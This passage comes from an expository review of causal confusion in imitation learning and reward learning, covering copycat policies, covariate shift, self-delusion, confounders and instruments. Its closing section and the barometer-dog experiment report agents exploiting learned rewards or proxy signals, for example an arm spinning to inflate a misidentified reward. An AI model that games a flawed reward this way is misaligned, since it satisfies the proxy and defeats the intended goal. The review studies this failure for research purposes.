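|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity on held-out data | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 metres | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 metres | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Perplexity here is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better. The policy with history predicted the expert better than the policy without history, but it drove about half as far between interventions and collided nearly twice as often. The size of the difference is uncertain because collision rates varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55). The pattern fits causal confusion, though the figures do not show what in the history caused the policy's errors. Wang and colleagues had also added noise to the expert's actions every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes, but this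 common precaution against distribution shift did not prevent the problem.

### Copycats and stalled cars

Many of these failures involve the same nuisance variable, the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call a policy that repeats that action a *copycat*. They expect copycats when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can recover those actions from past observations. For example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame after that. A copycat is wrong only once in this recording, but on the road it would never set off because it would keep repeating its own braking.

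To check whether cloned policies copy past actions, Wen and colleagues cloned experts on six simulated robot tasks, giving each policy the last two observations. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with about an eighth of the prediction error for Hopper and about a fortieth for a simulated humanoid. Policies whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating its last movement instead of bending.

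Wen and colleagues note that the planted input in the 2019 tests was always the previous action, so those tests are all copycat cases. Their remedy is to train the policy against a second network, which learns to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy learns to discard information that reveals the previous action but doesn't help predict the next one.

Speed can mislead a policy in a similar way. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes an *inertia problem* in policies trained in the driving simulator CARLA. In the recordings, a car that has stopped at a red light almost always stays stopped in the next frame. The policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again.

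Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to predict both the driver's action and the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages it to use visual cues, such as traffic lights and free space, instead of the speed reading. They also found that adding training recordings could make driving worse in unfamiliar conditions, because most driving footage shows the same few simple behaviours.

### The objection that this is only covariate shift

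*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes these failures to *covariate shift* rather than to a causal problem. Under covariate shift, the learner meets a different mix of situations from the expert, but the right action in each situation stays the same.

Spencer and colleagues begin with the 2019 graph, where the supposed confounder is the previous state and action. The learner's data include both, so neither is hidden. Under Pearl's definition, state and action are confounded only if P(action | state) differs from P(action | do(state)). Spencer and colleagues hold that the two are equal when the data contain every relevant variable. Behavioural cloning estimates P(action | state), so with unlimited data covering every state and a flexible enough model, it would recover the expert's policy without causal reasoning.

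If cloning fails, either the data are too few or the model cannot represent the expert's rule. The learner then has to make some errors, and these are uneven because it relies on features that predict the expert's actions well in most frames. Feedback compounds the errors. When a car brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, so it brakes again.

Spencer and colleagues use bounds on how fast such errors accumulate. In a task of T steps, a policy with error rate ε on the expert's states would make about Tε mistakes if mistakes had no after-effects. But a mistake can lead to states the expert never visited, where the policy may go wrong at every remaining step. The policy has T chances to make that first mistake, each with probability ε, and each mistake can lead to up to T more. The worst case is therefore of order T²ε, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the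 number of errors.

The bound can improve if the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit the same state. The expected number of mistakes is then at most TCε. This gives three regimes:

| Regime | Can the model represent the expert's rule? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Mistakes by plain cloning |
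|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Close to 0 with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, with a ratio of at most C | At most TCε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to order T²ε |

In the hard regime, reducing the errors to order Tε requires an expert who can advise the learner during training. In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues reach that order with the original recordings and a simulator. Their method, ALICE, runs the learner in the simulator to see which states it visits. One version then gives more weight to recorded states that the learner visits more often than the expert did.

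In the brake-light example, T is 1,000 frames and the light rule has an ε of 0.02. If pedestrians appear as often as before, the car spends half its time with a pedestrian ahead and the light off. That state makes up 1% of the recording, so C is 50. Tε is 20 mistakes, but the car makes 500. The bound TCε is 1,000, which is correct but doesn't rule out a mistake in every frame.

### Testing the objection

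The brake-light example supports Spencer and colleagues' mathematical argument. Holding the pedestrian fixed blocks the path between the light and the driver's next action. The driver always brakes when a pedestrian is ahead and never brakes when the road is clear, whether the light is on or off, so observation and intervention agree. The recording therefore contains enough information to identify the right rule, but only 20 of its 1,000 frames distinguish it from the wrong one.

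Spencer and colleagues also have experimental support. With 25 expert demonstrations per task, plain cloning nearly matched the expert on most common control benchmarks. For example, it scored −107.8 against the expert's −99.6 on MountainCar, and 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper. Spencer and colleagues report that repeating the 2019 experiments with stronger optimization and different models also gave reasonable results. If a better-trained network can solve the task from the same kind of data, the data were not missing any causal information.

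The distinction between a weak model and a hidden cause is less sharp than the objection suggests. Suppose the pedestrian detector is right 95% of the time. If the errors come from fog and no network could do better, the pedestrian is partly hidden, and the light and the braking are confounded even by Pearl's definition. If the image is clear and the network is just too small, there is no confounding, but the cloned car follows the light in both cases.

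A larger network or a reweighted recording would solve the problem in clear weather but not in fog. In clear weather, counting each of the ten frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off 50 times would make the detector the better guide. The method that estimates the weights would have to recognize those frames, though, which may be hard for the same reason. In fog, a weight can depend only on what the camera shows, so real and false sightings would get the same weight and the false ones would still outnumber the real ones.

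Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can perform badly, even with unlimited data, if the graph has an unobserved confounder. A simulated robot in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) has this problem because it cannot observe its own heading, and wind disturbs the compass it has instead. Policies that use the compass steer into walls when the wind changes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also treats the brake light as such a case, with the road hazard as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. That reading does not fit the original example, in which the pedestrian is visible through the windscreen.

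Some of the driving evidence probably involves hidden causes. Codevilla and colleagues' expert was a program with privileged information about the scene, so it could react to things the learner's camera did not show. The assumption that the learner observes everything holds for the brake light and MountainCar examples but may not hold for the inertia problem.

The two sides disagree less than their terms suggest, since de Haan and colleagues describe causal misidentification as an effect of distribution shift. When the learner can observe every cause of the expert's actions, covariate shift is the more accurate diagnosis, and it correctly predicts that better models and wider coverage will help. The causal graph also helps predict which correlations will fail. A correlation that depends on the expert's own past actions, such as the one between the brake light and the next braking, is likely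 to fail once the learner acts in the expert's place.

### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

The problem persists in current robots. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They note that the only general remedy, consulting the expert during training, is expensive, and that each known instance has otherwise needed its own fix.

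A policy can misuse its history by copying past actions too closely or by relying on them too little. The usual remedies for copying hide information about the past. For example, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a method that removes the car's past positions from half of the training examples. But in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite fault in diffusion policies, a newer type that generates a sequence of movements by gradually removing random noise. Older regression policies still repeated themselves more than the expert did, but in diffusion policies the link between one action and the next was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the expert's behaviour.

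Torne and colleagues trained diffusion policies to predict their past actions as well as their future ones, and report that this roughly tripled the success rate of policies with long histories. Wen and colleagues had earlier improved their policies by removing information about past actions. Which method helps depends on how the policy already uses its history.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested why history still causes problems. In one simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password, so it needed to remember how many buttons it had pressed. Policies that predicted 50 actions at a time did better than those that predicted 10, possibly because repeating the last movement is a poor way to predict a long sequence.

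The network was then trained to predict the correct number of button presses, the one fact it needed from the past. Its count became more accurate on new expert recordings. But on the robot's own runs, the accuracy of the count fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate from about 56% to 19%. The network had learned to infer the right quantity from cues that were reliable only while the expert was in control. Identifying the true cause of the expert's actions is therefore not enough if the policy has to estimate that cause from unreliable cues.

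Sobol Mark and colleagues blame a lack of coverage, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and recordings contain few of them. Their own method, BPP, uses a vision-language model to pick out a few important moments, such as a drawer opening, and gives the policy only those past frames and the current one. Many different histories then look the same to the policy. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, the average success rates were as follows:

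| What the policy receives | Average success |
|---|---:|
| Current observation only | 14.4% |
| Full history | 12.8% |
| Full history, trained to predict past actions | 31.8% |
| Current observation and selected moments | 53.6% |

When its policy received the full history, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with an empty gripper. In a mug-swapping task, adding demonstrations at first made the full-history policy worse, but with enough of them it caught up with BPP. This supports the covariate-shift diagnosis, because a hidden confounder would have left a gap no matter how many demonstrations were added.

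Guo and colleagues argue that their case is different. They leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small network to correct it, using examples in which a human operator takes over. The small network's target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the small network also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it then has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction with this input is equivalent to learning the operator's action directly, and they conclude that no amount of data removes the shortcut.

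In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time on its own. The correction raised this to 95% when the small network did not receive the large model's action, and lowered it to 40% when it did. But the proof does not rule out that more data would help. The ideal solution to the equivalent problem is a perfect copy of the operator, which would be a good policy. A small network cannot learn that from a handful of takeovers, and Spencer and colleagues blame this combination of a limited model and little data.

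Other misleading cues are unrelated to time. In a test with a real robot in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion was more common with a particular background colour, and the policy learned to use the colour as a cue. Tracing the failures to the demonstrations responsible, which showed horizontal pulls against a white background, and rebalancing the data produced a policy that succeeded 84% of the time. Feedback does not contribute to this failure, because the robot cannot change the background. Large pretrained models have not removed such problems. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes visual robustness as unresolved in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions.

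Some researchers now ask people to indicate what matters. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while playing 15 Atari games, and trained the network to concentrate its activity on the same parts of the screen. Compared with plain cloning, this raised scores by an average of 13% in the normal games and 27% in versions with the previous action drawn on the screen. In Q\*bert, drawing the action on the screen cut the plain clone's score from about 8,650 to 3,600. Gaze training raised it to about 5,840, recovering a little under half of the loss. In simulated driving, the gains were about 8% on both familiar and new routes.

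The method assumes that people look only at what matters, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit is not always true. They also say it is not designed for the copycat problem. A player's gaze can show that a digit in the corner is irrelevant, but it does not stop the network from relying on a previous action inferred from how the relevant objects moved.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets teachers explain themselves more directly. If a cup always stands next to a bowl during the demonstrations, a robot may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl, and then fail when someone removes the bowl. To prevent this, the teacher attaches a marker to the cup and says "pick up the cup", and the robot uses both to filter what it sees. It needs neither after training. In a user study, people needed fewer demonstrations and less total time to teach the robot, and it performed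 better in situations it had not seen. The method works when the teacher can point to the relevant object, but it is less clear how a marker would help with the password task, where the policy needed a count of the buttons it had already pressed.

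## When the demonstrator knew something the learner cannot see

In the brake-light example, the learner's camera showed everything the driver responded to, so more data and a better model could fix the problem. That no longer holds when the expert acted on information missing from the recordings. The learner can then fit the recordings perfectly, with unlimited data, and still be wrong about the results of its own actions.

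### One prize and one frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. Over 1,000 games, the expected counts are these:

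| | Expert opens box 1 | Expert opens box 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prize in box 1 | 500 | 0 |
| Prize in box 2 | 0 | 500 |

Let Θ be the box with the prize and A the box that the expert opens. Someone who sees the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\Theta = 1 \mid A = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The probability of a prize is an average over the two arrangements, weighted by how likely each one is after the choice:

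$$P(\text{prize} \mid A = 1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$$

This is a correct prediction about the expert. Now suppose an agent uses the same model to play. Before anyone chooses, the model gives each box a probability of ½, so the agent picks at random and happens to open box 1. The location of the prize had no influence on that choice. In the graph, the intervention deletes the arrow from Θ to A, so both arrangements keep their original weight of ½:

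$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(A = 1)) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

A sequence model, which predicts each item from the items before it, will give the first answer. The agent's choice looks the same in the model's input as an expert's choice, and in the recordings the expert always opened the box with the prize. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box the agent opens. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The error would not occur if the agent could see Θ before choosing, because its choice would then add no information about the prize.

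### Repeated choices

The false prediction does no harm when the agent has only one choice to make, but it does when later choices depend on it. Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five levers, where the best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

Suppose an imitator pulls lever 3 first and wins nothing. The chance that lever 3 is the best one started at 20%. If the imitator treats its own pull as an observation of the expert, the chance becomes

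$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33$$

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factors of 0.6 and 0.1 drop out and only the result counts:

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08$$

In the first calculation, a losing pull makes the lever look better, so the imitator becomes more likely to pull it again. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the imitator treated its pulls as observations, it settled on the best lever in one run and on a wrong lever in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more levers early on and chose the best one in 14 of the 15 final rounds. This pattern is more reliable than the details, because with the probabilities given, the imitator should never choose any lever with a probability above 0.6, yet in one run it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times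 out of 20.

Language models also produce text one piece at a time and take their earlier output as input. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outputs "Maxwell" as a guess at who wrote a research paper. In human writing, a stated name is usually evidence that the writer knew it, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues write that such text will reinforce the mistake if it ends up in the next model's training data. Neither group tested the idea on a full-scale language model.

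### Asking for success

Some agents choose actions by conditioning on a good outcome. The designer trains a model on recordings that include the final result, then asks it which action goes with a win. Ortega and colleagues object that choosing a goal is itself an action, so treating the goal as an observation gives the model false information about hidden facts.

Adding a third box to the game shows how imitation can lower an agent's win rate. Suppose experts who know where the prize is play 900 of 1,000 recorded games and always win with box 1 or 2. In the other 100 games, people without that knowledge open a third box, which has its own prize 70% of the time. Of the 970 wins, 93% came from the first two boxes. An agent that imitates the winners will open box 1 or 2 in 93% of its games, choosing between them at random. It will win about 51% of the time, compared with 70% if it always opened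 the third box.

Conditioning on success can mislead even when nothing about the world is hidden. In a card game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, an eighth win with three diamonds and a quarter win after starting with a heart, so only a third of wins start with a diamond. An agent that copies the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though it would always play two more diamonds and win if it started with a diamond. The skill of the player who makes the later moves confounds the model.

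### Treating past actions as interventions

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to choose each action from

$$P(A_{t+1} \mid do(a_1, \dots, a_t),\; o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where the *a*'s are the agent's own past actions and the *o*'s are what it observed. In practice, the agent draws a guess about the hidden fact from its current beliefs and acts as the expert would if the guess were true. It then updates those beliefs using only the result. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's.

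To calculate this probability, the agent needs to know the causal structure, which it cannot learn from recordings of these games, however many it has. The recordings would look the same if a host waited for the expert to open a box and then slipped the prize into it. There would still be 500 prizes in each box and no frogs found, but the arrow would run from the choice to the prize, and P(prize | do(A = 1)) would be 1.

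Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a network to make the right predictions without calculating them explicitly. The agent acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact says what the right action would have been at that point. Training adjusts the network towards the expert's answer, but the game continues from the agent's own action, so the network learns from histories in which its actions carried no information about the hidden fact. Consulting an expert during training is also the usual remedy for covariate shift, but here even a perfect model with unlimited recordings would need it.

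Fixed recordings cannot replace that expert. If the agent opens box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was somewhere else in that game. Learning from recordings alone would require assumptions about what is hidden, and Ortega and colleagues left it as an open problem.

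Douglas and colleagues retrain the model on its own games and their true results, without using an expert. In the card game, each round of retraining on wins doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the chance of doing so rises from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2, 2 in 3 and then 4 in 5. They prove that this converges to an optimal policy if the agent can observe the full state of the game and initially has some chance of taking every action. In the game with three boxes, each round would multiply the odds of choosing the third box by only 1.4, so the agent would need eight rounds to choose it more often than not.

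They also tested retraining on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct position in every game, and five had random ones. The experts in the recordings knew the whole code, so the model learned to predict that the lock would open once someone had flipped the last switches. Retraining the model on its own attempts reduced the gap between its predictions and the true results from 1.39 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining corrected its false confidence but could not provide the code.

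### A dog that presses the barometer

Agents that learn by trial and error can make a similar mistake. In Ashton's experiment, a simulated dog decides when to go for a walk. At each step it can wait, leave with a coat, leave without one, or press a button that sets a barometer to "high". The air pressure, which the dog cannot see, is equally likely to be high or low at each step. The barometer matches the pressure 90% of the time. The weather on the walk also matches it 90% of the time, with sun for high pressure and rain for low. Walking without a coat gives a reward of 8 in sun and −8 in rain, while walking with one gives 4 in rain and −8 in sun. Each wait or press gives a reward of −1.

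After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After a press, the chance of sun is 0.5 and the walk earns 0 on average. In all three strategies below, the dog leaves without a coat as soon as the reading is high.

| What the dog does when the reading is low | Calculated average | Measured average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waits for a high reading | 4.12 | 4.15 |
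| Puts on its coat and leaves | 3.48 | – |
| Presses the button, then leaves without a coat | 2.06 | 2.05 |

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. In every run, the on-policy algorithm, A2C, learned to wait, and the off-policy algorithm, DQN, learned to press the button. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, neither algorithm used the button. In a second version, where the pressure tended to persist from one step to the next, DQN again learned to press in all ten runs and A2C in none.

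DQN stores past steps in a memory and learns from random samples of them. Each stored step includes the barometer reading but not whether the dog had just pressed the button, so DQN gives the same value to all high readings, genuine or not. It values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. Because pressing always leads to a high reading and waiting does so only half the time, pressing looks better than waiting as long as high readings look better than low ones on average.

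Ashton suggests that the difference arises from the mixed memory and from DQN crediting policies that press the button with rewards earned by policies that don't. A2C learns only from what its current policy has just done. In its standard form, it also judges an action by the rewards over the next few steps, so a wet walk counts directly against the press that came before it. Comparing two algorithms cannot show which of these differences matters most, or that on-policy learning is safe in general. Ashton notes that giving the learner its previous actions as an input might solve the problem. A dog that knows it has just pressed the button can learn that the reading is uninformative.

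### Which graphs allow imitation

Imitation can sometimes succeed despite a hidden cause. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact condition for a single action when the reward is also hidden. The condition is the back-door criterion, restricted to variables the learner can see. Some set of these variables must block every path between the action and the reward that remains after the arrows out of the action are deleted from the causal graph. If such a set exists, cloning the expert's behaviour given those variables will match the expert's performance. Otherwise, no policy is guaranteed to match it.

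Zhang and colleagues give the example of learning to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the brake lights of the car in front, which the driver does see. In the causal graph where imitation fails, the light affects both the driver's acceleration and the reward. The learner cannot hold the light fixed, so the path from the action through the light to the reward stays open. In their numerical version, the driver always responds correctly to the light and earns 1 every time. To the learner, the driver seems to accelerate at random, so a perfect clone accelerates at random and earns 0.5.

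The second graph is the same except that the light no longer affects the reward directly. The driver still reacts to the light, but the reward depends only on the acceleration, positions and speeds. A clone that varies its acceleration at random, where the driver varied it with the light, does as well as the driver on average. Whether a clone can match the expert therefore depends on whether the hidden information helped the expert.

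For a series of actions, Bareinboim and colleagues also let an early action pass without a blocking set if it stops affecting the outcome once the later actions follow the learner's policy. This means a later action can make up for a bad early one.

They tested the condition on randomly generated models, 10,000 for each graph. In the three graphs that allow imitation, cloning from variables chosen using the condition came within about 0.05% of the expert on average. Cloning from everything visible did worse in two of the three, with gaps of 0.13% and 0.26%. Cloning from only the visible variables that the expert relied on also did worse in two, with gaps of 0.20% and 0.27%. The differences are small, but they show that neither simpler rule reliably matches the expert as closely.

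### Mazes with wind and tremors

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* applies the condition to much longer tasks, including the robot with the wind-disturbed compass. Checking a graph with a thousand time steps is impractical, so the 2026 study solves a short version and reuses the answer in a sliding window. This works if hidden influences last only a few steps and the causal structure is the same at every step. The designer also has to know the graph. In the maze tasks, the analysis removes the compass from the robot's inputs, or a vibration sensor if the robot is a humanoid in an earthquake zone.

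The study combines this selection of inputs with SQIL and IQ-Learn, two methods that let the robot practise and learn to return to situations like the expert's. The table gives the percentage of successful runs. The last column shows the result for the best of four methods that used every available input.

| Task | Expert | SQIL, selected inputs | IQ-Learn, selected inputs | Cloning, selected inputs | Best with all inputs |
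|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant robot, medium maze | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Ant robot, large maze | 55.9 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Selecting the inputs made a large difference for the ant robot and a smaller one for the humanoid in the medium maze. It made no clear difference in the last task, where even the expert rarely succeeded. Plain cloning fell behind as the mazes got longer, because its errors still compounded.

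The wind in these tests followed a different pattern from the wind in the demonstrations. When the pattern was unchanged, the methods that used the compass did about as well as the others, and sometimes better. They failed only after the pattern changed, so an evaluation under the original conditions would have missed the failures. The results are therefore evidence only about cases where a hidden variable shifts. The robot's true heading also stays hidden, so the exact condition for imitation does not hold in these mazes, and the method only approximates the expert.

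### Instruments against correlated noise

Sometimes neither the expert nor the learner can see the hidden cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. An expert sets the profit margin, but operating costs that the expert doesn't know about also change the final price. If those costs persist, they influence both the current market and the current price, and a learner will mistake their effect for part of the expert's rule.

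An *instrument* can separate the two. It is a variable that affects the learner's input, has no connection to the hidden noise, and affects the action only through that input. Suppose the current state is S = H + U, where H comes from the distant past and U is recent noise. H and U are independent and each has a variance of 1. The expert's rule is to choose 2S, but the noise also affects the recorded action, which is 2S + U. Fitting the action to the state gives a slope of

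$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(2S + U,\, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = \frac{4 + 1}{2} = 2.5$$

which is too steep. Comparing how the action and the state each vary with H gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(2S + U,\, H)}{\mathrm{Cov}(S,\, H)} = \frac{2}{1} = 2$$

which is the expert's rule. Shao and colleagues use the history up to *k* steps ago as the instrument. Their method, DML-IL, first learns to predict the present from that older history, then fits the expert's actions to the predictions. The history also gives the learner clues about what the expert could see and it could not, such as seasonal demand. The learner's target is the expert's average action given the history, since it cannot know everything the expert knew.

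Over T steps, the loss relative to the expert is at most

$$T^2(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$$

where *c* depends on the distribution of the noise, *ε* is the error left after training and *ν* is larger for a weaker instrument. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly the history reveals what the expert knew. Better training reduces *ε* but leaves *δ* unchanged.

In a simulated ticket market and three simulated robot tasks, DML-IL got more reward than the other methods, while plain cloning got little more than random behaviour. In the robot tasks, only the expert knew the target speed, which kept changing. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise became more persistent. In the ticket market it had nearly disappeared at *k* = 20, because a history that old is only weakly related to current demand.

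The method assumes that noise adds to the action and that noise from *k* steps ago is independent of current noise. Designers generally cannot verify *k* from the data, and Shao and colleagues warn against using the method where noise acts in more complicated ways, as it often does in healthcare. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, address part of this problem by testing for a valid instrument before learning any policy. They then learn the policy either in a simulator or from the recordings alone.

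### Inferring a reward from a better-informed expert

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour and then optimizes it. One version treats this as a contest. For each policy the learner might adopt, an opponent picks the reward that makes the expert look best by comparison, and the learner chooses the policy with the smallest gap:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{R}\; \big(E[R] - E_\pi[R]\big)$$

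The first term is the expert's average reward and the second is the learner's. If the gap is zero, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the family, and if it is negative, the learner does better. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a driver keeps a safe distance whenever the car takes action 1, and does so 90% of the time. A clone also keeps a safe distance 90% of the time. If the learner knows only that a safe distance is good, the contest leads it to always take action 1, so it outperforms the driver.

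The same calculation fails when there is a hidden cause. Suppose the car in front slows down half the time, and the right action depends on whether it does. The driver sees the brake light, which the learner cannot see, and always responds correctly, so the recordings show a safe distance after every action. The learner concludes that *any* policy will keep a safe distance, but a policy that always takes the same action succeeds only half the time. The predicted and actual success rates are 1 and ½, as in the prize-or-frog game. The error is now in the learner's estimate of what its actions will achieve, so knowing the right reward would not fix it.

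Bareinboim and colleagues' causal inverse reinforcement learning limits the contest to policies whose effects the learner can calculate. It finds a set of inputs that meets their condition for a series of actions, then removes inputs until removing any more would break the condition. It does this because an unnecessary input can make a policy's effects impossible to calculate from the recordings. Standard algorithms can then solve the contest. The method needs a correct causal graph, recordings of the outcomes the reward depends on, and a family of rewards that includes the true one. If the graph has no suitable set of inputs, as in the brake-light example, the method cannot start.

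### When observations reveal the hidden cause

Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion may be negligible in many practical settings. A camera image or a long prompt often contains enough detail to identify the task, and once the agent knows the hidden fact, observing an action and choosing it have the same consequences. The problem can also shrink gradually as the available clues become more reliable. Suppose a sign on the boxes points to the prize 99% of the time, and the agent reads the sign, then opens each box as often as the expert did when the sign read the same. The model still predicts a prize every time, but the agent wins about 98% of its games. If the sign is right only 75% of the time, the agent wins 62.5%.

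The results of an agent's actions can correct its beliefs only if they outweigh the false evidence it takes from having chosen those actions. With the five levers, choosing a lever multiplies its odds against each other lever by 6, and losing divides them by only 3. If the best lever paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a loss would divide the odds by 19, and the agent would quickly abandon a bad lever.

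However, adding sensors can hurt. The ant robot's compass carried information about its hidden heading, but relying on the compass became harmful once the wind changed.

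## Reward models that pass their tests and fail when optimized

Extra inputs can mislead a reward model as well as a policy, and the problem may go unnoticed until an agent starts to maximize the reward. Tien and colleagues call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward has low error on held-out test data but an agent that optimizes it scores poorly on the true reward. They studied it in simulation, where a known formula defines the true reward and can also generate the preferences.

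### Three checks on a learned reward

Tien and colleagues call a learned reward misidentified only if three conditions hold. The learned reward must correctly rank held-out pairs of trajectories (recordings of single attempts at a task), which rules out a model that learned too little. The policy trained on the learned reward must get a low true reward. And the learned reward must score that policy higher than it scores a good policy trained on the true reward.

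The last check matters because a bad policy may result from a failure of the reinforcement learning. The algorithm sometimes gets stuck on a policy that scores badly even on the learned reward. In that case, the good policy would have the higher learned reward, and a better search might have found it. If the bad policy has the higher learned reward, a better search will not help, because the problem is in the reward itself.

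Both outcomes occurred with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. After 780 comparisons, the learned reward was higher for the policy trained on it (1,608) than for the good policy (1,101), so the failure came from the reward. After 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward ranked the two correctly, at 191 for the trained policy and 816 for the good one. The trained policy still succeeded only 33% of the time, against 86% for the good one, because reinforcement learning failed to find a policy that scored as well on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah's true reward was easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs.

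### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues' main experiment uses three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 324 of its trajectories, with the share of random actions ranging from 0% to 100%. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The results are averages over three runs.

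| Task (test accuracy) | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher (96.6%) | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 82.7% |
| Feeding (97.6%) | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching (92.8%) | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1.3% |
| | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97.0% |

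In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but no arm in those data spun that fast. Speed correlated slightly with reward in the recordings, so the model gave it a small positive weight.

A small weight in a learned reward does little harm until the input it multiplies becomes large. Suppose the learned reward is −*d* + 0.01*v*, where *d* is the distance to the target, from 0 to 2, and *v* is the arm's speed, from 0 to 10 in the recordings. In the recordings, the speed term adds at most 0.1, so it can reverse the ranking of two states only when their distances differ by less than 0.1. But an arm that spins at a speed of 300 gains 3 points from the speed term, more than the 2 points it could gain by moving from the farthest point to the target.

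The Feeding robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then past the person's head. The Itch Scratching robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. To find out why, Tien and colleagues used saliency maps, which measure how much the learned reward changes with each input. The method comes from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which had already warned that learned rewards might rely on misleading correlations.

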